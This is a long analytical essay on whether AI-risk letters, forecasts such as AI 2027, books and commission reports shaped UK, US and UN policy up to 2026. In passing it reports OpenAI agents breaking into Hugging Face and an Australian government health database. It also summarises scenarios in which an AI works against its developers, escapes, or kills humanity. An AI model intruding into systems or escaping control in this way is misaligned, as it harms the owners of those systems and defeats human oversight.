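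There is a reasonable case that the letters changed the agenda. Existential risk was an aside in the white paper, and within eight weeks it was a subject for the prime minister's meeting. The pause letter became public at the start of that period. In April, the twelve MEPs responded to the letter by asking for a global summit, weeks before Britain announced one. In June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks up to the most extreme, and that this was why leading on AI also meant leading on safety.

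There were plenty of other reasons to worry in the same weeks, though. OpenAI had released GPT-4 on 14 March, four months after ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May, and company heads met Vice President Kamala Harris at the White House three days later. In April, the investor Ian Hogarth published a long essay in the Financial Times calling for companies to slow the race to "God-like AI", and in June the British government made him chair of its taskforce. When Sunak referred to "pioneers", he could have had in mind the signatories of either letter, Hinton on the news, or the three men he had met in person.

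Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who became Sunak's representative for the summit, described a different concern. He told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but, until 2023, had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic. Clifford was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading companies and helped design the taskforce that spring. On his account, officials were trying to fix the state's lack of knowledge about a technology that private companies were building. They could have noticed this problem without any letter, although one signed by those companies' heads would have made it harder to ignore.

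The view that the letters reflected a change already under way fits the extinction statement better than the pause letter. British policy had started to change before the statement came out, so the statement probably influenced how Sunak explained the summit more than his decision to hold one. The pause letter appeared early enough to have contributed, but so did GPT-4, and their effects are hard to separate without internal emails or drafts from April and May 2023.

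### The call for red lines

Campaigners brought a more specific request to the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree on international prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. The signatories included two of the twelve MEPs from 2023, Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky. The organisers gave examples, such as keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but left scientists and diplomats to decide the list.

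Governments are about to miss that deadline. On 23 November 2026, at an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked them to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's closing document called for investment in AI capacity in poorer countries. On 24 November, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed to agree on common baselines for the most capable systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

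Attention to AI, by contrast, grew. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022. On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which held the presidency, arranged the meeting. Bengio, Altman and Amodei spoke, and Bengio asked for international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

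The red lines call had little to do with this. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and on the day of the Council meeting Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. The call did not produce the UN's new institutions for AI either. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, but its mandate dates from agreements that states made in 2024, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Just before the Geneva meeting, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) still urged governments to adopt red lines.

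The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, used the phrase "red lines" about AI. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026) reported in September that he wanted common safety limits and independent verification. This was a public statement, but the phrase is too common to show where he got it, and groups of scientists had used it about AI before the 2025 call.

The United States was the main obstacle. Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, in a speech covered by Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue must not drift towards global governance. The two largest AI powers did reach a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation,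 but it fell far short of a list of prohibitions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence in parliaments

The October 2025 statement's demand for a ban was raised most clearly in the British House of Lords, where the campaign group ControlAI had helped several speakers prepare. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt asked the government whether it would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, cited the statement in support (Hansard, 2026). She said it was backed by 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 members of the public. Lord Clement-Jones cited the red lines call, which he had signed, but mistakenly said it included a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. That demand comes from the October statement and does not appear in the red lines call.

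The speakers disagreed mainly about whether anyone could enforce a moratorium. Hunt pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention and to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the government's AI institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Markham argued that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, which needs enriched uranium and vast facilities. Training the largest models also takes vast facilities, at least for now, which weakens his comparison. He also argued that a one-sided moratorium would leave the development of superintelligence to North Korea or al-Qaeda. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, offered no moratorium and said that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it. She said she could not speculate about legislation.

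Three weeks earlier, peers had relied on the 2023 texts instead. Lord Fairfax opened that debate by quoting the extinction statement, although in his question to ministers he cited a recent warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Lord Goldsmith quoted both the statement and the pause letter, and Baroness Ritchie mentioned that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed the statement (Hansard, 2026). Politicians were still using both texts nearly three years after the pause letter, and brevity probably helped. Peers had about four minutes each in the January moratorium debate, and reading out the 22-word extinction statement and a few famous signatories takes well under a minute.

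By September 2026, legislators had proposed a ban in two countries. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it, but his government said it was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had drafted the bill, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, and was campaigning in Parliament before the October 2025 statement. The campaign and the statement had the same aim, so the bill would be weak evidence of the statement's influence even if it had become law.

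In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their own bill on 23 September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, doesn't mention the statement, and the bill is stricter. It would make the ban permanent, whereas the statement set conditions for lifting it. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and imprison violators for up to 20 years. The bill also needed a definition of superintelligence, which campaigners could leave vague. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which a strict regulator might apply to models already on sale.

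The bill is a formal proposal, the third step on the scale, and it contains the pause that no government would consider in 2023. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass because Republicans controlled Congress and legislators had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

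## Did politicians who read long AI forecasts and books act on them?

US Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, which had come out seven weeks earlier, and that he was worried. In September 2026, his views on regulating AI were much the same as before he read it. Representative Brad Sherman drafted a bill with help from a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book published in September 2025, but he had been warning about intelligent machines since 2007. Five months after *Situational Awareness* appeared, a congressional commission proposed something close to the government project it had forecast, but nobody has shown that the commissioners got the idea from it.

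### How a long text persuades

In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its AI research, the staff lose track of the work, and the newest system turns out to have goals they didn't intend. A sceptic can accept some of these steps and dispute the rest, but can only accept or reject the 22-word extinction statement as a whole, because it doesn't give a chain of causes.

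Readers can also retell the story. Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in early 2027. That autumn, researchers find signs that their best system is working against them, someone leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government leaders has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, they keep using it because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills humanity with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, they shut it down, build more transparent systems and still end up ahead of China.

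The AI Futures Project complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", so it attached dates and quantities to its own. Readers can therefore compare its scenario with events month by month. Five supporting forecasts cover when advanced AI will arrive, how fast it will then progress, computing power, the goals AI systems might acquire, and security.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with four others, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when a particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers tend to find a scenario more believable when it includes more detail, even though the added detail makes it less probable. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and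 Daniel Kahneman reported that professional forecasters thought a break in US-Soviet relations was more likely when the description included a Soviet invasion of Poland as the trigger.

Few politicians can check a forecast of computing power, but they can look at who made it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, co-author Scott Alexander describes Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster in a RAND forecasting programme and Thomas Larsen as the former head of a group that advised policymakers in both parties. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a well-regarded forecast in 2021. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth rather than promise not to criticise the company, which was evidence that his warning was sincere.

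### What happened when someone checked the numbers

In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published the most detailed technical criticism, which concerned the forecast of when AI would match the best human programmers. The forecast relied partly on "time horizons", a measure developed by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR had found that time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025.

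One version of the *AI 2027* model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes *T* months, then *N* doublings take

*T*(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(*N*−1)) = 10*T*(1 − 0.9^*N*)

The total never exceeds 10*T*, however many doublings are needed. If *T* is five months, for example, the time horizon becomes infinite within 50 months. The starting point also makes little difference, as the table shows for a target of 2,000 hours, about a working year.

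| Time horizon today | Doublings needed | Months if every doubling takes 5 months | Months if each doubling is 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 55 | 34 |
| 1 second | 23 | 115 | 46 |

A system that starts out 3,600 times worse reaches the same level only about a year later. When titotal ran the real model with absurdly short starting horizons, it still predicted excellent AI programmers within a few years. Much of the result came from the assumption, and the data had little effect on it.

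Lifland conceded several errors and revised the model, but defended the accelerating curve. He argued that an AI that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon, which a curve with constant doubling times never reaches. That is a fair reason to expect acceleration at some point, though it doesn't support 10% in particular. He also said the authors had drawn on other methods and their own judgement.

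Lifland told AXRP that the timing in AI 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, but by publication that median had moved to 2028, and some co-authors expected a longer wait. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of the year, the project released a new model that put the full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because the team now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the meantime. These are shifts of a few years, and rapid progress in 2026 has made the original timing look less eccentric than it did to critics in 2025.

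At least one official, the White House AI adviser Sriram Krishnan, noticed the revised dates. He remarked that people who name a forecast after a year should rename it when they change the year. His point about the title was fair, because many more people saw the title than the probability distributions behind the forecast. In his widely reported remarks on AI since then, Vance has mentioned neither titotal's criticism nor the new dates, so there is no sign that the revisions affected him.

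### What Vance said

Vance spoke about *AI 2027* in an interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, recorded in Rome and published on 21 May 2025. Douthat asked about the downsides of AI, "not even on the apocalyptic scale", including how people might respond to feeling obsolete. Vance was fairly relaxed about jobs because he thought new technology more often makes workers productive than replaces them. He was more worried about young people turning to chatbots instead of each other. He also imagined a world without effective cybersecurity, in which no bank account was safe and AI disrupted communications in space.

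He then said he was worried and added, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on." He didn't name the paper or its author, but he almost certainly meant *AI 2027*, because Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo about it the week before. He said he had not listened to that episode.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, again setting aside what he called the ultimate Skynet scenario, a reference to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vance said he didn't know, and that Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if the United States paused and China did not. He thought the Pope was better placed than the American government to provide moral leadership on the subject.

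People who wanted AI companies to slow down were pleased that the vice president had read the scenario at all. But Vance did not say that he found it convincing, and the dangers he listed did not include the scenario's central one, an AI company losing control of its own system. Douthat's questions had twice steered him away from that subject. The interview is clear evidence that Vance paid attention to the scenario, but weak evidence that he agreed with it. *AI 2027* makes no recommendations that he could have adopted or rejected, so the best available test of its influence is whether he became more willing to slow AI down.

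### His positions before and after

As a senator in July 2024, Vance told a committee hearing that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He suspected that the rules would protect those companies from competitors. In February 2025, as vice president, he told an international summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity rather than AI safety. In *JD Vance Unveils America's AI Doctrine* (2025), Soliman summarised the speech as a promise that America would lead in AI and resist regulatory overreach.

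Two months after the interview, the Trump administration published an AI plan subtitled "Winning the Race". Its main purpose was to remove obstacles to building AI, but it also included money for research on understanding and controlling AI systems, as well as testing of the most capable models for national security risks. Vance was only one of many people who could have influenced the plan.

Vance's public remarks in 2026 were more uneasy. He called the Pope's letter on AI "profound", according to *Vance hails Pope Leo's AI encyclical as 'profound'* (2026). Two days later he told Air Force cadets that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions, according to Whitford's *US Vice President Vance backs Pope's stand on human control* (2026). In September he told a Christian podcaster that he sensed "really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, and gave the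 example of a burial ceremony for a retired model, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026).

None of this made Vance keener on slowing down. On 14 September, after the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace, reporters asked him about a pause. He said the administration was concerned and wanted to "regulate smartly", but that the Chinese were in a long-term race with the United States, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). He found it odd that so many companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse", a remark that Sunil also reported in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026). He had voiced the same suspicion in 2024 and had given Douthat the same answer on China.

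On 29 September the White House announced an executive order and an accord with the industry. Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). He also said a Skynet takeover was "just not gonna happen". He called hacking the most obvious danger from frontier models and wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, adding rules only if those failed (IANS, 2026, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*).

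| Date | Danger he emphasised | Position on rules or a pause |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Large companies using safety to gain an advantage | Wary of rules those companies ask for |
| February 2025 | Excessive regulation | Opportunity before safety |
| May 2025 | Cyberattacks, isolation, disruption in space | Unsure that a pause is possible, because of China |
| May 2026 | Machines deciding whom to kill | Humans must make such decisions |
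| September 2026 | Cyberattacks, careless companies | No pause; liability and competition first |

Cyberattacks are the main link between the 2025 interview and his later position. But a vice president gets intelligence briefings on hacking, and by September 2026 AI agents had broken into real companies. Both were better reasons to worry about cyberattacks than a scenario he had read 16 months earlier.

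Vance may also have had electoral reasons for sounding both worried about AI and opposed to regulation. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, called this position a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans looking beyond Trump. "Frankenstein" refers to Vance's complaint that AI companies were building a Frankenstein and then asking for regulation. This explanation is speculative, but a politician whose voters distrust AI and whose backers invest in it would have reason to talk this way regardless of what he had read.

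### *Situational Awareness* and the Manhattan Project proposal

Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka recommended *Situational Awareness* on X in September 2024, about six weeks before he won the election, and repeated its forecast of human-level AI by 2027 with superintelligence soon after. She held no office at the time, and her post is not evidence that her father or his advisers read the essays.

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress, published its annual report. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to MeriTalk, the report defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and able to "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The Washington Times (2024) described the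 aim as surpassing anything China had created. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who considered the commission well respected in Washington, wrote in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* that the recommendation made every AI policy researcher's phone light up. Little else in the document had caught his attention, he wrote.

This clearly resembles *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that the US government would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and also compared the effort to building the atomic bomb. Many people who work on AI policy discussed Aschenbrenner's essays that summer, so some of the commissioners or their staff could well have read them.

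But the Manhattan Project was already a common comparison. The economist Samuel Hammond had called for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety" in Politico in May 2023. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that allies of Trump were drafting an executive order to launch several "Manhattan Projects" for military technology. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, advised the head of Palantir, a company that sells AI software to the military. He defended the proposal to Reuters by saying that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the global balance of power, a view that a China hawk could hold without having read Aschenbrenner.

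The two texts also differ on safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable American lead partly so that the government could use some of it, perhaps several months, to make superintelligence controllable. The commission's recommendation covered long-term contracts for AI companies and priority access to supplies, but didn't call for using any of the lead this way. If the commissioners did borrow from him, they left out his main reason for thinking that racing could be safe.

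*Situational Awareness* may therefore have made the proposal easier to imagine, but the public record doesn't show that it led to the proposal. Congress had not funded the programme a year later, when Trump ordered a national effort to use AI for scientific research and compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order did not set out to build AGI.

### How a warning becomes a reason to race

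Aschenbrenner meant *Situational Awareness* as a case for racing, so readers who took it that way understood it correctly. *AI 2027* could also encourage a government to go faster, though this is less obvious because its story can end in human extinction. It claims that superintelligence may come soon, that whoever controls it will dominate everyone else, and that its developers may fail to control it. A politician who accepts the first two claims but doubts the third will find in it a strong argument for building superintelligence before anyone else does.

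Even accepting the third claim may not be enough. Suppose a country can race or pause. If it races, it builds superintelligence first, and there is a probability *p* that nobody can control the result, at a cost *D*. If it pauses, there is a probability *q* that a rival builds superintelligence anyway, with the same chance of losing control. If the rival does keep control, the country that paused suffers domination, at a cost *L*. The expected costs are:

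- racing: *pD*
- pausing: *q*(*pD* + (1 − *p*)*L*)

Let *D* be 1 and *L* be 0.3, so that domination is 30% as bad as extinction, and let *p* be 0.5. If *q* is also 0.5, the expected harm is 0.5 from racing and 0.325 from pausing, so the country should pause. If *q* is 1, the expected harm from pausing rises to 0.65, so racing is better. When a rival is certain to continue, pausing is worse for every value of *p* below 1, so persuading a politician that loss of control is very likely does not give them a reason to pause.

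The model leaves out a lot, including the chance that racing makes loss of control more likely, but it fits what Vance told Douthat. He was unsure whether China would also pause (*q* in the model), and a vivid account of the dangers of superintelligence does not address that doubt. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the committee carries on because it fears China, so Vance may have understood the story and recognised his own dilemma in it.

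The slowdown ending could also mislead him. In that version the United States pauses briefly, fixes the problem and beats China, which suggests that safety depends on having a lead. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose leaders want a worldwide halt, published a response, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, that praised the scenario highly but described only the race ending as realistic. It says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

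In July 2026 Larsen and others published a report that did make a recommendation: a deal between the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, so that superintelligence would arrive over perhaps a decade rather than a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Verification addresses Vance's objection, because a government that can check whether its rival has slowed down no longer has to guess at *q*. When Vance answered questions about a pause two months later, he still talked about China as a competitor to stay ahead of.

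### A book that a congressman could hold up

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue goals nobody intended and kill everyone as a side effect. Like *AI 2027*, the book includes a story, in which an AI called Sable escapes its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares also make drastic demands, which *AI 2027* does not. They want an international ban on developing superintelligence, monitoring of anyone who has more than a handful of advanced AI chips, and countries willing to destroy illegal data centres by force.

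The website for Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* carries praise from Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House official who worked on nuclear weapons policy. Their praise is evidence that people with experience of government took the book seriously, but neither man held elected office.

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a congressional hearing and recommended it, saying that the title told it all and complaining that AI companies were ignoring the problem it raised. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, published by his office, says he also consulted Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, on a bill. The bill would fund research grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards,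 to find ways of detecting and preventing self-awareness, self-replication and independent goals in AI systems.

This is the clearest link between any of the three texts and a formal proposal, because it names the author who helped. But the bill is far milder than the book. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas Sherman proposes to spend "a few million" dollars studying how to keep AI from acquiring goals of its own. In his summary, Sherman recalls the pause that Elon Musk and others asked for in 2023 and says that no future pause is likely either.

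Sherman was worried about AI long before the book was published. In a 2007 speech, he described engineered intelligence as potentially more explosive than the spread of nuclear weapons and predicted that computers would design still more intelligent computers. Researchers with the same concern seem to have overlooked him for years. The book gave him an expert to consult and a recent bestseller to cite and show on camera. He might have introduced a similar bill without it, though perhaps not with Soares's help or in the same year.

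He also used a book of more than two hundred pages much as British peers used the extinction statement. At the hearing and in the summary of his bill, he relied on the title, a six-word claim that people can understand without reading the book. The book's argument may have mattered more in his office's conversations with Soares, where someone had to decide what a research programme should look for.

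Yudkowsky and Soares also collected remarks about dangerous AI by American politicians of both parties, made before *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. In "Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?", which accompanies the book, they wrote that the world had made headway in the few months since the book went to print.

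## When do official and commissioned reports become law?

In December 2020 Congress put 19 recommendations of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) into a defence act, three months before the commission published its 756-page final report. In California, a panel of academics finished a report of about 50 pages of analysis and principles in June 2025, and by the end of September the governor had signed a law that repeated some of the report almost word for word. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, wrote a plan of about 280 pages for the US State Department in 2024, but Congress has not enacted its central proposals. The International AI Safety Report has the support of about 30 governments but proposes no legislation.

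All four reports had a government client, which the independent forecasts that Vance and others read did not.

| Report | Client | Length | Form of recommendation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI final report, March 2021 | Congress | 756 pages | Draft bills and executive orders | 19 earlier recommendations in one defence act, several more in the next |
| Gladstone AI action plan, March 2024 | State Department | About 280 pages | Staged plan leading to a new regulator | Press attention; no rule traceable to it |
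| California Report on Frontier AI Policy, June 2025 | Governor of California | About 50 pages | Eight principles, no bill text | State law SB 53, September 2025 |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 and February 2026 | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Almost 300 pages, then 220 | None | Speeches and summit discussions |

### A commission that drafted its own bills

Congress created the NSCAI in 2018 and asked it how the United States should develop AI for national security. Members of Congress nominated 12 of the 15 commissioners, according to the Wired article *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security* (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google served with him.

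Schmidt once asked a friend with a doctorate on commissions why most of them fail. The friend answered that people write a very nice report, everyone admires it "and then nothing happens", as Schmidt recalled in *Thinking Forward After the NSCAI and CSC* (2023), the transcript of an event at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. Schmidt's staff decided to write the legislation themselves. NSCAI's *Final Report* has 16 chapters of general recommendations, followed by "Blueprints for Action" that set out steps for each agency. It also includes draft bills and executive orders.

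A report that includes draft legislation saves a legislator's staff a lot of work. If a commission recommends only that the head of the Pentagon's AI centre report to someone more senior, an aide who likes the idea has to find the law that governs the centre, choose the words to change and check that they don't conflict with anything else. With a competent draft, the aide can start by looking for votes.

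The commissioners also published early. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) explained that holding ideas back until the final report would not serve the national interest, and pointed to that year's timetable for defence and budget legislation. The timetable mattered because of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, so a provision that gets into it will almost certainly become law. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has gone through this bill, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

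The commission itself counted 19 of its recommendations in the December 2020 act, while ExecutiveGov's *National Security Commission on AI to Disband in October; Robert Work Quoted* gives the figure as "over 19". One provision made the head of the Pentagon's AI centre answer to the deputy secretary of defence, and another used an exchange programme to bring in staff from technology companies. These successes are poor evidence that a 756-page report can influence legislators, because they were working from interim reports and memos. Schmidt joked in 2023 that he wondered whether anyone had read the whole final report.

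The counts are less precise for the period after the final report. Lamberth (2021), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, found "several" of its recommendations in the next National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), but said the act lacked stronger measures on recruitment and research infrastructure. MeriTalk's *Sens. Portman, Heinrich Introduce Bipartisan AI Bills* reported that the two senators had introduced bills to enact more of the recommendations. Schmidt estimated in 2023 that "something like two-thirds" of the commission's draft legislation had become part of the NDAA. He was speaking from memory at a friendly event, and his estimate covered only the draft legislation, not all the commission's recommendations.

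Congress was less generous with money. In *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) asked it to keep doubling non-defence spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026. More than two years later, the commission's former director, Yll Bajraktari, repeated the request to senators (*Written Statement of Yll Bajraktari*), and in 2024 the Senate AI Working Group was still encouraging Congress to reach that level "as soon as possible".

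Congress made the Pentagon respond to the report. *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, required the defence secretary to tell Congress every year for two years whether he intended to carry out each recommendation that concerned his department. He had to give a timetable and a plan for those he accepted, and he could reject others if he gave a justification.

The commission's critics thought its recommendations were easy for Congress to accept. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who had helped organise protests at Google against military work, told Wired that an "extraordinarily conflicted" body was writing policy that could bring large technology companies hundreds of millions of dollars. Ben Winters, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, complained that the recommendations heavily favoured using AI and did little to constrain it. The commissioners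 did ask the United States to affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to discuss with its rivals how AI might destabilise a crisis. But most of their recommendations would have given the Pentagon more AI and the industry more customers, so few companies had a reason to lobby against them.

### How commissions usually fare

The NSCAI began with a good idea of how likely the government was to adopt its recommendations. In *What Makes Commissions Successful*, the political scientists Tama and Kirchhoff (2019) briefed it on all 55 national security commissions the US government set up between 1981 and 2009. Tama had checked what the government did about each commission's most prominent recommendations in the two years after its report. He distinguished commissions that followed a disaster, such as the 9/11 Commission, from "agenda commissions", which the government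 creates to work out policy on a complicated subject.

| Fate of key recommendations | After a crisis | Agenda commissions |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 56% | 31% |
| Partly adopted | 15% | 17% |
| Not adopted | 29% | 52% |

Because the NSCAI was an agenda commission, Tama and Kirchhoff told its members that a political scientist would bet on about half of their recommendations leading to some action. The gap between the columns is a reason for caution in crediting a report with a law passed after a disaster, since frightened legislators are more willing to adopt almost any proposal.

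The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in the same year to study cybersecurity, also drafted bills. It published 82 recommendations in March 2020 and turned 54 of them into more than 250 pages of legislative proposals, according to FDD's *Recipe for Success* (2025). Nine months later, 22 of its provisions were in the same defence act as the NSCAI's 19. Within two years the government had fully or partly implemented 58% of the recommendations, compared with an average of 48% for agenda commissions. That is a difference of about eight recommendations out of 82, though the percentages aren't strictly comparable because Tama's average counts only the most prominent recommendations.

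This commission had other advantages besides draft text. Four of its members were sitting legislators, and one of them, Jim Langevin, chaired a subcommittee of the House committee that writes the defence bill. Mark Montgomery, its executive director, also credited luck, because the pandemic had disrupted lobbying and the commission's proposals were readily available to people who needed material for the bill. Comparing the 54 recommendations that had draft bills with the 28 that did not would be a better test of whether drafting helps, although the staff presumably wrote bills for the ideas that seemed most likely to pass.

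Adoption can also be undone. The share of Solarium recommendations that the government had fully implemented fell from 48% to about 35% in one year, according to FDD's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*. The foundation now houses the commission's successor and has an interest in the commission's reputation, which makes this unflattering figure more credible.

### A client that kept its distance

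The State Department commissioned a report from Gladstone AI in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Gladstone's staff interviewed more than 200 people over more than a year, including executives at leading AI companies and government specialists in weapons of mass destruction. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* dates the report's public release to 11 March 2024.

Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed in *Defense in Depth* that the government first put interim safeguards in place, including export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. According to Claims Journal's *Government Commissioned Report* (2024), it would use the time gained to build up basic oversight, then create a regulatory agency and a legal regime for AI development, and finally extend the regime to other countries. *Defense in Depth* recommended several overlapping controls so that the failure of one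 would not be disastrous. One of its more drastic proposals was a legal limit on the computing power a company could use to train a model.

The report's cover carries a disclaimer that the authors' views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN and confirmed that the department had paid for the work. CNN's *AI could pose 'extinction-level' threat to humans and the US must intervene* still named the department in its headline. A reader who saw only the headline could easily have thought that the government itself was warning of extinction, when it had only commissioned a report on the subject.

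Commissioned research routinely carries such disclaimers, so this one doesn't prove that officials disliked the plan. A bigger problem was that the department conducts foreign policy and cannot license a company in San Francisco or create a domestic regulator. An enthusiastic secretary of state could have lobbied the White House and Congress for most of the plan but could not have carried it out.

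Three months after publishing its plan, Gladstone AI (2024) condensed it into a guide for Congress. It pointed out where its recommendations agreed with existing legislative proposals and urged legislators to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. The presidential election was then five months away, and once Donald Trump had won it, a licensing agency was unlikely to be created. The government later tightened export controls on AI chips for a time, but it had introduced the first major controls in October 2022, before it hired Gladstone, so this overlap with the plan is weak evidence that anyone acted on it.

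### From a veto to SB 53

California is the best-documented case of a report leading to a law about catastrophic risk. It began with SB 1047, a bill that Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, steered through the legislature in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to test them for catastrophic dangers, keep the ability to shut them down, hire independent auditors and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in an analysis of a later bill, he objected to a solution that was not "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

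Newsom then asked a group of experts to supply that analysis. According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so companies and legislators who had disliked it had less reason to suspect the group of reviving it.

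In February 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, which at that stage was mostly a bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported some disappointment among safety advocates that the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements. The state Senate passed it 37–0 before the experts had finished their work.

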